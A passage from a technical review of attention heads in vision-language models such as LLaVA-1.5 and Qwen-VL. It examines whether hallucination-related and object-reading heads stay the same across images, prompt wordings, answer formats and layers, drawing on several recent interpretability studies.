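Wang and colleagues next compared each hallucinated noun with a correct noun from the same caption, matched as closely as possible in position. For every head and each of the four shares, they divided the average difference by its standard error, separately for two halves of the captions. The cosine similarity between the two resulting patterns, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, ranged from 0.757 to 0.996 across the two models and two settings.

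They also picked the 10% of heads with the largest deviations in one half and measured their share of the total squared deviation in the other half, which was 21% to 33%. To estimate the share expected by chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the differences, one caption at a time, and repeated this 1,000 times. The same heads then accounted for 10% to 12%.

Some heads do deviate consistently. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top 10% is about 102 heads, which account for two to three times their proportional share of the deviation. The other 900 or so still account for 67% to 79% of it, which is hard to reconcile with a small, closed set of hallucination heads. The measure also doesn't count how many heads are in the top 10% of both halves. Because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on individual heads, they say they can't tell whether the deviations cause hallucination, result from it, or reflect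 partial self-correction by the model.

Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, and the share of attention available for the model's own earlier words grows as the caption gets longer. Unless the nouns are matched by position, a comparison of hallucinated with correct nouns can therefore end up comparing late words with early ones.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, measured how strong this effect is. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is guessing. On captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B, using only the position of the word gave 83.2%, while the best of the seven published detectors they tested reached 83.4%.

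Two of those detectors use attention. SVAR adds up a word's attention to the image, and PAS adds up its attention to the caption so far. Both performed almost as well on LLaVA-1.5-13B when Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced the photograph with a plain grey image and kept the caption. A signal like this would look extremely stable from image to image, but only because it hardly depends on the image.

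The matched comparison in Role-Break guards against this. When Wang and colleagues also removed the normal trend in each head's attention along the caption, the cosine similarity and the share of the top heads changed by only about 0.03.

Their hallucination detector, trained on some photographs and tested on others, gives better evidence that particular heads matter on new images. For captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a simple linear classifier reached an AUROC of 92.6% when it received each head's four shares separately, and 82.7% when it received only layer averages. The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B were 96.4% and 89.2%. The averages contain the same kind of information but don't identify the heads, so which heads change their attention must carry over to photographs the classifier has never seen. But the classifier combines small clues from about a thousand heads, so it can succeed even if no single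 head deviates every time.

There is also direct evidence that single hallucinations differ. Wang and colleagues grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated caption words by how the attention shares deviated from those of correct words in similar positions. They found three groups. One had unusually high attention to the image, another had unusually high attention to the model's own earlier words, and the last had unusually low attention to the image. An average over all the hallucinated words would partly cancel the first group against the last. (Averages also depend on the task, since the direction of the link between image attention and hallucination reverses between POPE questions and captions.)

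### What a stable average can hide

To see how averages can differ from single images, suppose that a model with 1,024 heads relies on five of them for each photograph. Two are always the same, and the other three come at random from a pool of 30.

Suppose a model uses five heads on each photograph, two that are always the same and three drawn at random from a pool of 30. A researcher scores each head by the fraction of 500 photographs on which the model uses it, then repeats this on 500 new ones. Both times, the two fixed heads score 1.0, the heads in the pool score about 0.1 each, and all the others score 0. The two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.998, but two photographs share on average only 2.3 of their five heads, the two fixed ones plus 3 × 3/30 = 0.3 from the pool.

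Correcting the two fixed heads would affect every photograph in this model. Adding three heads from the pool to make a fixed list of five would mostly be wasted effort, because each of the three matters for only one photograph in ten. To find out whether real models behave this way, researchers have to score heads on each image separately.

### Scoring heads on one image at a time

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* does this by removing many heads at once. The researchers chose 200 COCO photographs that each had one main object, asked the model to name the object in a single word, and kept only the photographs it got right. To switch a head off, they replaced the keys and values it reads from the image with averages from 100 other photographs, so the head still received image-like input but no information about the photograph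 being tested.

For each photograph they recorded the logit of the correct answer under 10,000 different random selections of switched-off heads. Then they fitted a linear model:

predicted logit = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if head i was on in that run and 0 if it was off, and θᵢ is the head's contribution for this photograph. The logit is scaled to be 0 with all heads off and 1 with all heads on. The linear model explained 82% of the variance for LLaVA-1.5-7B on average, and at least 77% for each of the ten models in the study. One photograph takes about 0.8 GPU hours for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which helps explain why few studies use this method.

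To see how often each head matters, the researchers took each photograph and switched heads on in order of their contribution for that photograph until the logit reached 80% of its normal value. Some heads were needed for many of the photographs and others for only a few. When the researchers clustered the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by their contributions across images, they found two main groups. They call these sample-agnostic heads, which contribute whatever the photograph shows, and sample-specific heads, which contribute only for some photographs.

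The study prints the five heads with the largest contributions for three photographs. It numbers layers and heads from zero.

| Photograph | Top five heads (layer, head) |
|---|---|
| Dog | (15, 22), (14, 26), (20, 5), (14, 29), (16, 4) |
| Boat | (17, 9), (14, 29), (18, 12), (20, 12), (17, 18) |
| Doughnut | (17, 30), (14, 29), (20, 5), (15, 22), (17, 18) |

The lists for the dog and the boat share one head, those for the boat and the doughnut share two, and those for the dog and the doughnut share three. These overlaps are all well above chance, since random lists with the same number of heads in each layer would share between 0.1 and 0.2 heads on average. Of the ten different heads in the table, only (14, 29) is on all three lists, and six are on just one. We can't tell how common each kind of head is from three photographs that the researchers picked as illustrations, but the pattern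 looks a lot like the invented model above.

L14H24 and L14H13, the top two localization heads that Kang and colleagues found in the same model, are not among the five largest contributors on any of the three lists, whether Kang and colleagues' numbering starts at zero or one. These heads were the best at marking the named object in a picture, and they may still contribute something to naming it.

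A head can also keep the same role across images while transferring different content. The researchers converted each top head's output into the words it favours most. For the dog, head (20, 5) favoured "dog" and "fetch". For the doughnut, the same head favoured "bread", "cookies" and "pie". Head (14, 29) was less specific, favouring words such as "fish" and "water" for the boat. Heads like these seem to pass on the category of whatever the picture shows, so labelling (20, 5) a dog head after seeing one photograph would be a mistake.

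Which sample-specific heads contribute seems to depend on what the picture shows. In a plot of the contributions for up to 15 photographs of each object, photographs of the same object fell close together even when the object's size and position differed. Related objects, such as different animals, were usually close together too. Plots for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B were similar. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, pictures also grouped by content in a set of 300 that mixed photographs, sketches and clip art.

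This evidence comes mostly from t-SNE plots, which reduce many dimensions to two and keep near neighbours together, but the distances between clusters are unreliable. The study doesn't report how many top heads two photographs of dogs share on average, or how many a photograph of a dog shares with one of a boat. It also covers only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers draw on the same heads, which matters more for hallucination.

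### Do hallucination heads change from word to word?

Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, attribute hallucinations to a "dynamic subset" of the attention heads in each layer. Their method, SPIN, therefore chooses heads anew for each "text query token". It keeps the k heads that attend most to the image and suppresses heads with low image attention. If "query" has its usual meaning in attention here, the selection can change from word to word within one reply, as well as from one question to the next.

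SPIN reduced hallucination scores by a factor of up to 2.7 without changing F1, and ran up to 1.8 times as fast as the alternatives. These results fit the idea that the relevant heads keep changing, but they don't prove it. A head's attention to the image varies with every word, so any method that selects heads by their current image attention will produce a changing list, whether or not the causes of hallucination change. A useful control would be a fixed list of the same length, made from the heads SPIN selects most often. If it worked just as well, the changing selection would be unnecessary.

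In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, Yang and colleagues reduced hallucination in captions by switching off the same 20 heads for every image. Both findings could hold if a few heads contribute to hallucination in most captions and a larger number contribute occasionally. A fixed list would include the first kind, while selecting heads at each word could include both, provided that low attention to the image is a good indicator that a head is contributing to hallucination at that word. Wang and colleagues found a group of hallucinated words with unusually high image attention, which suggests that low attention is not always a good indicator, although they measured attention across all heads together, not in the few that SPIN would suppress.

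### Rewording the same question

The image-to-text study also tested whether the prompt's wording affects the heads' contributions in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers had ChatGPT write nine new versions of their prompt, such as "Name the primary element in the photo, limiting your answer to one word," and computed the contributions of all heads on 40 samples for each version. The cosine similarity to the contributions under the original wording ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, with an average of 0.95. The prompt that asked for the "primary focus" of the photo had the lowest similarity, and it arguably also differs most in meaning from "main object".

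If two prompts each relied on the same number of equally important heads, the cosine similarity would equal the fraction of heads they share, so a value of 0.91 would mean that about one head in 11 had changed. Real contributions are unequal, and a few large ones dominate the cosine, so many smaller contributors could change without lowering it much. The study does not report top-k overlap or the similarity between different images under one prompt, which would be the natural comparison.

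Even so, 0.95 is strong evidence that this model uses largely the same heads to name the main object however the user phrases the request. The figure comes from ten English prompts that all ask for the same thing and require a one-word answer, which is a mild test because only the wording changes.

### Pointing at an object and naming it

In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024), Bi, Guo and colleagues varied the information about the target in the prompt. They studied nine models of the LLaVA family with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, built on Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 3 and Phi-3. Their 5,700 samples came from PointQA, a dataset of counting questions about a marked region of a picture. Every answer is one token, a digit from 1 to 7, so earlier words in the reply can't influence the attention at that token.

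The questions come in three types:

- General questions don't name the target, as in "How many objects are there?"
- Object questions name it, as in "How many people are in the picture?"
- Super questions use a broad category, as in "How many beings are there?"

Bi and colleagues ran each type with and without the region's box drawn on the picture, for six conditions in total. For every head, they summed the attention from the answer token to all image tokens and, separately, to those inside the box. They averaged both sums over the samples and compared the resulting heatmaps.

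Drawing the box did not change which heads attended to the image, and those heads did not concentrate more on the marked region. Naming the object made some heads that were inactive for general questions with a box, such as (30, 12), send more attention to the image. The broad category in super questions had little effect.

It seems odd that a visible box would have less effect than a word in the question. Perhaps a word gives a head something specific to match against the picture, while a box only adds a few coloured pixels that the vision encoder has to detect and pass on. Bi and colleagues don't test this. They conclude more generally that heads respond to visual or linguistic context.

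They compare heatmaps by eye and don't report how much the top heads overlap across the six conditions, so it is unclear how many heads the object's name brings in. They also measure attention rather than contribution. The image-to-text study found no significant correlation between the two in any of its ten models, so head (30, 12) may attend more to the image without affecting the count.

Kadir and Sonntag, also using attention scores, tested a similar change in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the query type changed, typically little more than half of the top 100 heads stayed in the top 100. Compared with the near-identical contributions under nine rewordings, this suggests that the wording of a request matters much less than what it asks the model to look for. The two results come from different models and scores, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

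### Asking for the small objects first

Chen, Yang and colleagues found that detectors such as SVAR and PAS relied on word position across ordinary variations of the captioning prompt. They then kept the task but changed the order of the answer, asking the models to describe the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see things first and the prominent objects afterwards. LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in these captions. To compare the prompts fairly, the researchers scored only objects that appeared in both captions of the same photograph. With the new order, SVAR and PAS fell to nearly chance, and detectors that compare the image with the word or read objects directly from the image tokens did better. The size of the effect varied between models.

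SVAR and PAS each produce one number per word, so this experiment can't show which heads changed. It does raise a problem for lists of hallucination heads. Researchers often find these heads by comparing hallucinated and correct words in ordinary captions, where the hallucinated words tend to come later, so a head that only behaves differently near the end of a long caption could also score well. Scoring the same heads on captions that begin with the small objects would distinguish such heads from those that promote unsupported words, which should keep their high scores when those words come first.

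## Do different tasks use the same heads?

LLaVA-1.5-7B relied on largely the same heads however researchers phrased a request to name the main object, but those prompts all required a one-word answer. A user may also ask the model to transcribe a sign, describe a scene or answer yes or no. These tasks differ in what the model has to find in the image and in the form of the answer, and both seem to affect which heads matter.

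### Four tasks on the same photographs

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared heads across four tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They collected 12,000 COCO photographs that already had human annotations for every task, so they could keep the photograph and change only the instruction:

- Question answering: a short question, such as what kind of animal is in the picture.
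- Text reading: transcribe the writing inside a blue box drawn on the photograph.
- Captioning: describe the image in one sentence.
- Retrieval: say yes or no to whether a caption fits the photograph. The researchers ranked 50 captions by the probability of "Yes".

They scored every head separately for each task, using 7,000 of the photographs. To score a head, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and recorded how much the model's performance on the task fell.

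In both models, a small number of heads mattered far more than the rest. When the researchers muted the highest-scoring heads together, performance dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it levelled off after 26 heads for text reading and 30 for captioning, or about 3% of the model's heads, with the other two tasks in between. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it levelled off after 23 to 25 heads. The important heads were densest in the middle layers, which Wang, Hu and Jiang describe as a shared backbone. Beyond this backbone, retrieval relied more on early and middle layers, text reading and captioning relied more on middle and late layers, and question answering relied on heads throughout the model.

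The evidence that tasks share heads is a set of heatmaps, without a count of the heads the tasks have in common. Two tasks could depend on the same ten layers but use different heads in them, so the heatmaps are better evidence about the depth of the heads than about whether the tasks share them.

The scores also have weaknesses. The average that replaces a head's output still contains information about the photograph, because the other heads in the layer processed it too. Captioning is also hard to score one head at a time. LLaVA-1.5-7B reaches only 0.13 out of 1 on the captioning metric, BLEU-4, with all its heads working. BLEU-4 counts word sequences that match human captions, so a head could look important for captioning simply because replacing it changes the phrasing.

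### What the neurons add

The study does measure sharing between tasks for neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward steps. Wang, Hu and Jiang scored each neuron by how much its push towards the correct answer weakened when they replaced one of the task's important heads. They took the top 1% of neurons for each task and grouped them by the tasks they served. Most served only one task. They then muted one group at a time and measured the relative drop in performance.

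| Task | Neurons for this task only | Most damaging shared group | Neurons for all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5.9% / 14.8% | 10.7% / 26.0% (with retrieval) | 1.4% / 4.1% |
| Text reading | 6.5% / 9.2% | 9.8% / 12.5% (with question answering) | 0.2% / 3.9% |
| Captioning | 6.2% / 7.4% | 14.3% / 16.1% (with question answering and text reading) | 3.9% / 5.3% |
| Retrieval | 2.7% / 1.8% | 6.3% / 3.4% (with question answering) | 1.2% / 1.0% |

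The first figure in each cell is for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the second for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The middle column shows the most damaging of seven possible groups, which exaggerates its lead somewhat, but random sets of the same size caused much smaller drops. In both models, the most damaging group always includes neurons that also serve question answering. The neurons common to all four tasks matter little, so the tasks seem to share neurons through partial overlaps rather than one general-purpose core.

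The overlaps also depend on what is in the photographs. Every photograph in this collection contains writing, because the researchers needed annotations for text reading. They painted over the writing and repeated the captioning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Muting the neurons shared by captioning, question answering and text reading then reduced captioning performance by 4.4%, down from 14.3%. Muting those shared only by captioning and question answering reduced it by 11.0%, up from 5.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same reversal. A map of captioning components made from photographs of street signs and shop fronts may therefore not hold for photographs of animals.

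The heads need not show the same pattern, even though the neurons were chosen through them, because different heads in two tasks can feed the same neuron.

### Heads that read text in images

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, looked for heads that read printed text, which they call OCR (optical character recognition) heads. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B on a task borrowed from text-only models, in which the model has to repeat one fact, such as a numeric passkey, hidden in a long document. They rendered the document as 2 to 12 images and calculated where each character of the answer was on the page. The image patches that overlap those characters are the evidence patches.

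A head scores a hit on an answer token if the model writes that token correctly while the head attends most to an evidence patch. The head's OCR score is its number of hits divided by the number of tokens in the answer, so three hits on a four-token passkey give a score of 0.75. Baek and colleagues call a head an OCR head if it scores above 0.1 on at least 120 of 1,200 test documents and averages above 0.1 over all of them.

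Baek and colleagues compared image-reading heads with retrieval heads, which copy words from a long text. The Jaccard index between the two lists of heads was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. They conclude that the two kinds of head are clearly distinct.

That conclusion is too strong for Qwen2-VL-7B. There were 91% more OCR heads than retrieval heads on average, and a difference in list length lowers the Jaccard index. If that ratio holds in both models, the index would be only 0.52 even if every retrieval head were also an OCR head. The index of 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B would then mean that about three quarters of its retrieval heads are also OCR heads, and the index of 0.133 for InternVL2-8B would mean that about a third are. Retrieval heads make up only 3% to 6% of all heads, so roughly 6% to 11% of them would also be OCR heads by chance.

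The strongest retrieval heads, which copy from text, also seem to read text from images, but the strongest OCR heads seem to do very little copying from text. Baek and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-7B reason step by step through questions about text in images and averaged the scores of the ten strongest heads of each kind. The retrieval heads had a retrieval score of 0.47 and an OCR score of 0.29, while the OCR heads had an OCR score of 0.40 and a retrieval score of only 0.01.

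Masking gives the clearest evidence that different tasks use different heads. The table shows F1 scores after Baek and colleagues masked 20 heads of each kind. DocVQA questions are about scanned documents, while the evidence in Natural Questions and HotpotQA is ordinary text.

| Model and test | 20 OCR heads | 20 retrieval heads | 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
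| Qwen2-VL-7B, Natural Questions | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HotpotQA | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B, DocVQA | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, Natural Questions | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| InternVL2-8B, HotpotQA | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

Masking OCR heads worsens answers about document images in both models but barely affects answers from plain text. Retrieval heads matter for plain text in three of the four cases. In Qwen2-VL-7B they also matter for document images, which is consistent with the large overlap.

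Retrieval heads copy text, however, so this comparison can't show how far OCR heads differ from heads that read ordinary pictures. A localization head that marks whatever the text refers to might mark a printed number as readily as a dog, and the OCR score would count it. Applying both the localization score of Kang and colleagues and the OCR score to the same model would show how much the two groups overlap. The neuron results suggest at least some overlap between tasks, because Wang, Hu and Jiang found that text reading suffered more when they muted neurons it shares with question answering than when they muted neurons used only for text reading.

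### Yes/no questions, multiple choice and captions

The answer format can change even when the photographs and objects stay the same. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, studied this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and repeated the analysis on Qwen-VL-Chat, another model from 2023. They distinguish three pathways by which information reaches the answer:

- Image to input text: the words of the prompt take in information from the picture, which the answer then picks up from those words.
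- Image to output text: the words of the reply look at the picture directly.
- Text to text: the words of the reply draw on earlier words.

For the text-to-text pathway they score a head by its immediate effect on the next word. They take the token's vector just before the head's layer, convert it into word probabilities as if it were the model's final output, and repeat this with the head's output added. The head's effect on a word w is

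effect(w) = log P(w | vector + head output) − log P(w | vector)

and its score is the average effect on correct words minus the average effect on hallucinated ones. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is "no", and that adding a head's output raises the probability of "no" from 0.20 to 0.25 and lowers that of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.27. The effects are log 1.25 = 0.22 and log 0.9 = −0.11, so the head scores 0.33 on this question. Heads that promote hallucination have the lowest scores. The method needs only one run of the model, but the step that converts vectors into words was trained on the output of the last layer, so its readings in early layers are rough.

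Qian and colleagues ranked all heads on each dataset and correlated each ranking with the one from adversarial POPE questions about COCO photographs. For the multiple-choice task, they built a version of POPE from the same images and objects, with four options and a letter as the answer.

| Compared with adversarial POPE on COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| POPE on COCO, absent objects chosen at random | 0.82 | 0.79 |
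| POPE on GQA photographs, adversarial | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Multiple-choice POPE on COCO | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The ranking of heads stayed mostly the same with another collection of photographs, but changed almost completely when the questions went from yes/no to multiple choice. The ranking for captions was also very different, and its correlation with the yes/no ranking was −0.01 in Qwen-VL-Chat. Two unrelated rankings of 1,024 heads would usually have a correlation between −0.06 and 0.06, so the yes/no ranking is almost useless for predicting the rankings for the other two tasks in Qwen-VL-Chat.

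Part of this gap probably comes from the score, which favors heads that write the correct answer, because that answer is "yes" in one format and "B" in the other. The same heads could find the fork in the picture in both formats and pass that information to different writing heads. Multiple choice is also harder, because the model has to compare four objects, sometimes to pick the absent one, and then attach a letter to its choice. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 81% of the adversarial yes/no questions correctly and 64% of the multiple-choice ones. The correlations cover all heads, so they don't show exactly how many of the 20 strongest hallucination heads remain in the top 20 when the format changes.

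Qian and colleagues scored heads in the image pathways by their attention. At the first mention of an object that is in the picture, they sum a head's attention to the object's region. For absent objects, they sum its attention to the whole image. The head's score is the average of the first sum minus the average of the second. They dropped the subtraction for Qwen-VL-Chat because its heads spread some attention over most of the image, so subtracting would have favoured heads that barely attend to the image. To separate the pathways, they gave the model captioning prompts that already named some objects and asked it to describe others, then scored heads separately at the objects in the prompt and those in the reply.

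The two rankings were largely uncorrelated in both models, although the top ten heads on each list attended to the image more than the average head. This agrees with Kadir and Sonntag's finding in Qwen3-VL-8B that measuring attention from a different token replaced about half the list. A model may use one group of heads to read the image while processing the question and another while writing its response.

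### Which pathway does each format use?

Qian and colleagues next blocked attention to the image, first from the reply tokens and then from the prompt tokens. The POPE figures below are averages over its three sets of questions about COCO photographs.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, nothing blocked | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| POPE accuracy, reply cannot attend to the image | 81.6% | 82.5% |
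| POPE accuracy, prompt cannot attend to the image | 49.9% | 50.4% |
| Captions with a hallucinated object, nothing blocked | 52.2% | 43.4% |
| Captions with a hallucinated object, reply cannot attend to the image | 62.4% | 78.4% |

The models answered yes/no questions almost as well when the reply couldn't attend to the image, but they could only guess when the prompt couldn't. In captioning, blocking the reply's attention to the image raised the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 14.6% to 32.4% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 13.5% to 48.0% in Qwen-VL-Chat.

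A model produces its first word from the last token of the prompt, so blocking the reply's attention to the image tests a one-word answer only if the block covers that token. If it doesn't, the tiny drop on POPE is expected. The collapse when the prompt can't attend to the image shows either way that the image reaches a yes/no answer through the prompt.

This affects which task to use for finding heads. A score computed from the words of the reply measures attention that the model uses when the reply is a caption, but these models have little need of the image while writing the answer to a yes/no question.

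### Where more image attention changes its meaning

The link between image attention and hallucination also changes with the task. In their Role-Break study of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, Wang and colleagues tested how well each head's image-attention share separates hallucinated words from correct ones. Even within one task, some heads attended more to the image at hallucinated words and others attended less. The prevailing direction on POPE questions was the opposite of the one on COCO captions.

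A rule such as "low attention to the image signals hallucination" can therefore hold for one task but not another. It can also fail within a task if it treats all heads alike.

The two settings differ in more than the task, however, because the model chose its own words in the captions, while the researchers supplied the answers on POPE. Attention on POPE therefore shows how the model reacts to an answer it has been given. A head that attends to the image after a wrong "yes" would behave differently from one that fails to attend to it before the model names a fork in a caption. This difference may explain the reversal, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

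They also trained hallucination detectors on the heads' attention to one source at a time, keeping the heads separate. These are the average AUROC values over six models:

| Attention to | POPE (yes/no) | AMBER (yes/no) | COCO captions | M-HalDetect (descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 95.4 | 95.7 | 93.2 | 82.2 |
| User's text | 96.1 | 96.7 | 91.7 | 81.1 |
| Model's own earlier words | 88.5 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 82.7 |
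| System prompt | 88.3 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 77.4 |
| All four | 96.5 | 97.4 | 94.6 | 84.4 |

Attention to the user's text is the best single source of information for detecting hallucinations on yes/no questions, and attention to the image is the best for COCO captions. Attention to the model's own earlier words is much less informative than attention to the image on yes/no questions, which makes sense because a yes/no answer has few or no earlier words. The two are about equally informative on M-HalDetect, a set of longer descriptions in which experts marked the errors. The detectors learn how to weigh each head within a benchmark, so the same head can count as a sign of hallucination on POPE and of accuracy in captions. Their good results on every benchmark therefore do not mean that one set of weights would work on all of them.

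### Does a concentration score make datasets agree?

Bi and colleagues found a similar problem with plain image attention. Their LLaVA-type models had similar patterns of image attention on the general counting questions of PointQA, but the patterns differed on POPE and on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, mainly in the first few layers. Converting the intermediate vectors into words suggested a reason. The model's preferred answer settled after the early layers on POPE and MMBench, but kept changing through the middle layers on the counting questions. They attribute this to the counting questions requiring the model to look twice, first to identify the marked object and then to find others like it.

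They responded by adding a second measure, concentration, which is high when a head's attention falls on a few tokens. With attention weights α and N tokens, it is

H = −Σ α log α

C = 1 − H / log₂ N

All logarithms are base 2. C is 0 for a head that spreads all its attention evenly over 576 image tokens and 1 for a head that puts it all on a single token. Unlike the spatial entropy of Kang and colleagues, C does not depend on where the tokens are, so four strongly attended patches give the same value whether they form a block or sit in the corners of the image.

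The formula has a further problem if the sum covers only the image tokens and the weights are not rescaled. A head that spreads 5% of its attention evenly over the image then gets C = 0.93, and one that spreads 50% evenly gets 0.45, though neither focuses on any part of the image. The score would partly measure how little attention a head gives the image, so a head that ignores the image would look sharply concentrated.

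Bi and colleagues plotted every head by image attention and concentration on five datasets. They describe each model's plots as consistent across the datasets, especially for the 13B models. They offer little evidence that adding concentration resolves the disagreement, because they give no figures for agreement with and without it, and they describe the layer-by-layer pattern with concentration as similar to the pattern from attention weight alone.

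They also compared the datasets using earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one plot would have to move to match another. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B still behaved differently on POPE than on the other benchmarks. The distance compares only the shapes of the plots, so two datasets could match closely even if different heads occupied the same positions in the two plots. The concentration score is a useful addition to the description of a head, but it hasn't been shown to select the same heads on every dataset.

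Their ablations are better evidence that several tasks need the same heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the 20 top-scoring heads from the first third of the layers lowered accuracy by 24 points on MMBench, 28 on POPE and 21 on QBench, a test of low-level image quality. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers lowered it by 3 to 4 points. A second version of the experiment gives similar drops from slightly different starting accuracies, so the exact sizes are uncertain. These heads may not be specific to images, though, because anything that breaks early processing would hurt every benchmark. Testing the ablated model on questions without pictures would show whether that happened.

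### General heads and task-specific heads

The most plausible general heads are those that bring image information into the words of the prompt. Models fail at yes/no questions without that route, and the important heads for all four tasks in *From Heads to Neurons* cluster in the middle layers. The early heads that Bi and colleagues removed may be general in a broader sense, helping the model process any input. No one has published a count of the individual heads that several tasks share in either case, so the evidence for generality so far concerns a region of the network and a type of work.

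Heads that turn the evidence into an answer seem specific to the answer format. This is the best-supported finding here, since the near-zero correlations between yes/no and multiple-choice questions appear in two models with different base language models. It matters for hallucination heads because researchers select them for their effect on the words of the answer. A list made from captions, such as the 20 heads that Yang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B, should be presumed specific to captions until someone finds the same heads with yes/no questions.

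OCR heads fall in between. They are clearly specialized in two models, but they may include most of the retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, and their overlap with heads that find ordinary objects is unknown. The heads that read the image while the model writes its answer also look distinct from those that read it while the model processes the prompt, although that result rests on attention scores in two models from 2023.

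## Are these heads in the middle layers?

Different tasks seem to rely on the same region of the network more than on the same individual heads, and papers often place that region in the middle layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is roughly right for the heads that carry information about a named object into the answer. But hallucination heads tend to be in deeper layers, the first few layers also attend heavily to the image, and the pattern varies between models.

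*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues most directly for the middle layers, based on how much the model attends to the image when it writes an object's name. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) reports the same causal test on two model families, with the important heads at a different depth in each. The table compares these two studies' results with those of three others.

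| Study | Model | What it measures | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attention to the image at object words in captions | 5–26, in two stages (5–18 and 19–26) |
| Jiang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 and Shikra-7B | The same | First stage at 3–14 and 3–13 |
| Kang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Compact attention to the image at the end of a phrase | 14th layer for the top two heads |
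| Bi and colleagues | Nine LLaVA-type models | Attention to the image at a one-digit answer | Early and middle |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Effect of removing a head on wrong and correct words | Middle and deep |
| Yang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | The same | Second half |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B | Causal effect on naming and locating objects | Early to middle |
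| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | InternVL-3.5-8B | The same | Middle to late |

Part of the disagreement is about the word "middle". Bi and colleagues divide each model into thirds, so the early third of a 32-layer model ends at about layer 10. Jiang and colleagues count layers 5 to 18 of the same model as middle layers, so a head in layer 8 is a middle head in their paper but an early head in Bi and colleagues' paper. About six of those 14 layers are in the early third. In MiniGPT-4, which also has 32 layers, about eight of the 12 layers in Jiang and colleagues' first stage are in the early third.

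### Two stages in LLaVA-1.5-7B

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO photographs and sorted the object words into 4,397 correct and 1,842 hallucinated ones, using only the first token of each object's name. For each word they computed the visual attention ratio (VAR) of every head. VAR is the image-attention share measured at an object word in a caption instead of at the end of a phrase. The average VAR over the correct words was high throughout layers 5 to 26. They plot the heads of each layer in order of VAR, so the plot shows how many heads in a layer attend to the image but not which ones.

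They split these layers into two stages using the logit lens, which converts intermediate vectors into scores for words. They first applied it to the output of each layer's attention step to measure how much that step added to the score of the correct object word. The steps in layers 5 to 18 added little, and those in layers 19 to 26 added more. They then applied it to the image tokens. Up to layer 18, the highest-scoring words had little to do with the token's image patch, but from layer 19 they mostly matched it.

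The paper concludes that the model first gathers visual information at the object word (visual information enrichment) and then interprets it (semantic refinement). The attention data support the first step fairly well. The claim that the model can't interpret the image tokens before layer 19 is weaker, because the logit lens is imprecise in earlier layers, and those layers could use the information in a form the lens can't decode.

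To detect hallucinations, Jiang and colleagues average VAR over all the heads in each layer and add up the averages for layers 5 to 18. This score, SVAR, averaged 1.70 at correct words and 1.25 at hallucinated ones, so heads in these 14 layers put an average of about 12% of their attention on the image at correct words and 9% at hallucinated ones. SVAR was also higher at correct words in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and MiniGPT-4. Part of the difference may come from word position, since SVAR's detection performance fell nearly to chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B when the prompt asked for the small objects first.

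The stage boundaries are also loose. The supplement to *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* says that identifying the ranges "remains somewhat subjective". Shikra attends heavily to the image in almost every layer. At correct object words, its heads in layers 3 to 13 put about 53% of their attention on the image on average. Jiang and colleagues fitted a seventh-order polynomial to Shikra's layer totals to make the rise in the middle visible. They used layers 5 to 18 for both the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, although the 13B model has 40 layers. The range therefore covers normalised depths of 0.16 to 0.56 in the 7B model and 0.13 to 0.45 in the 13B model.

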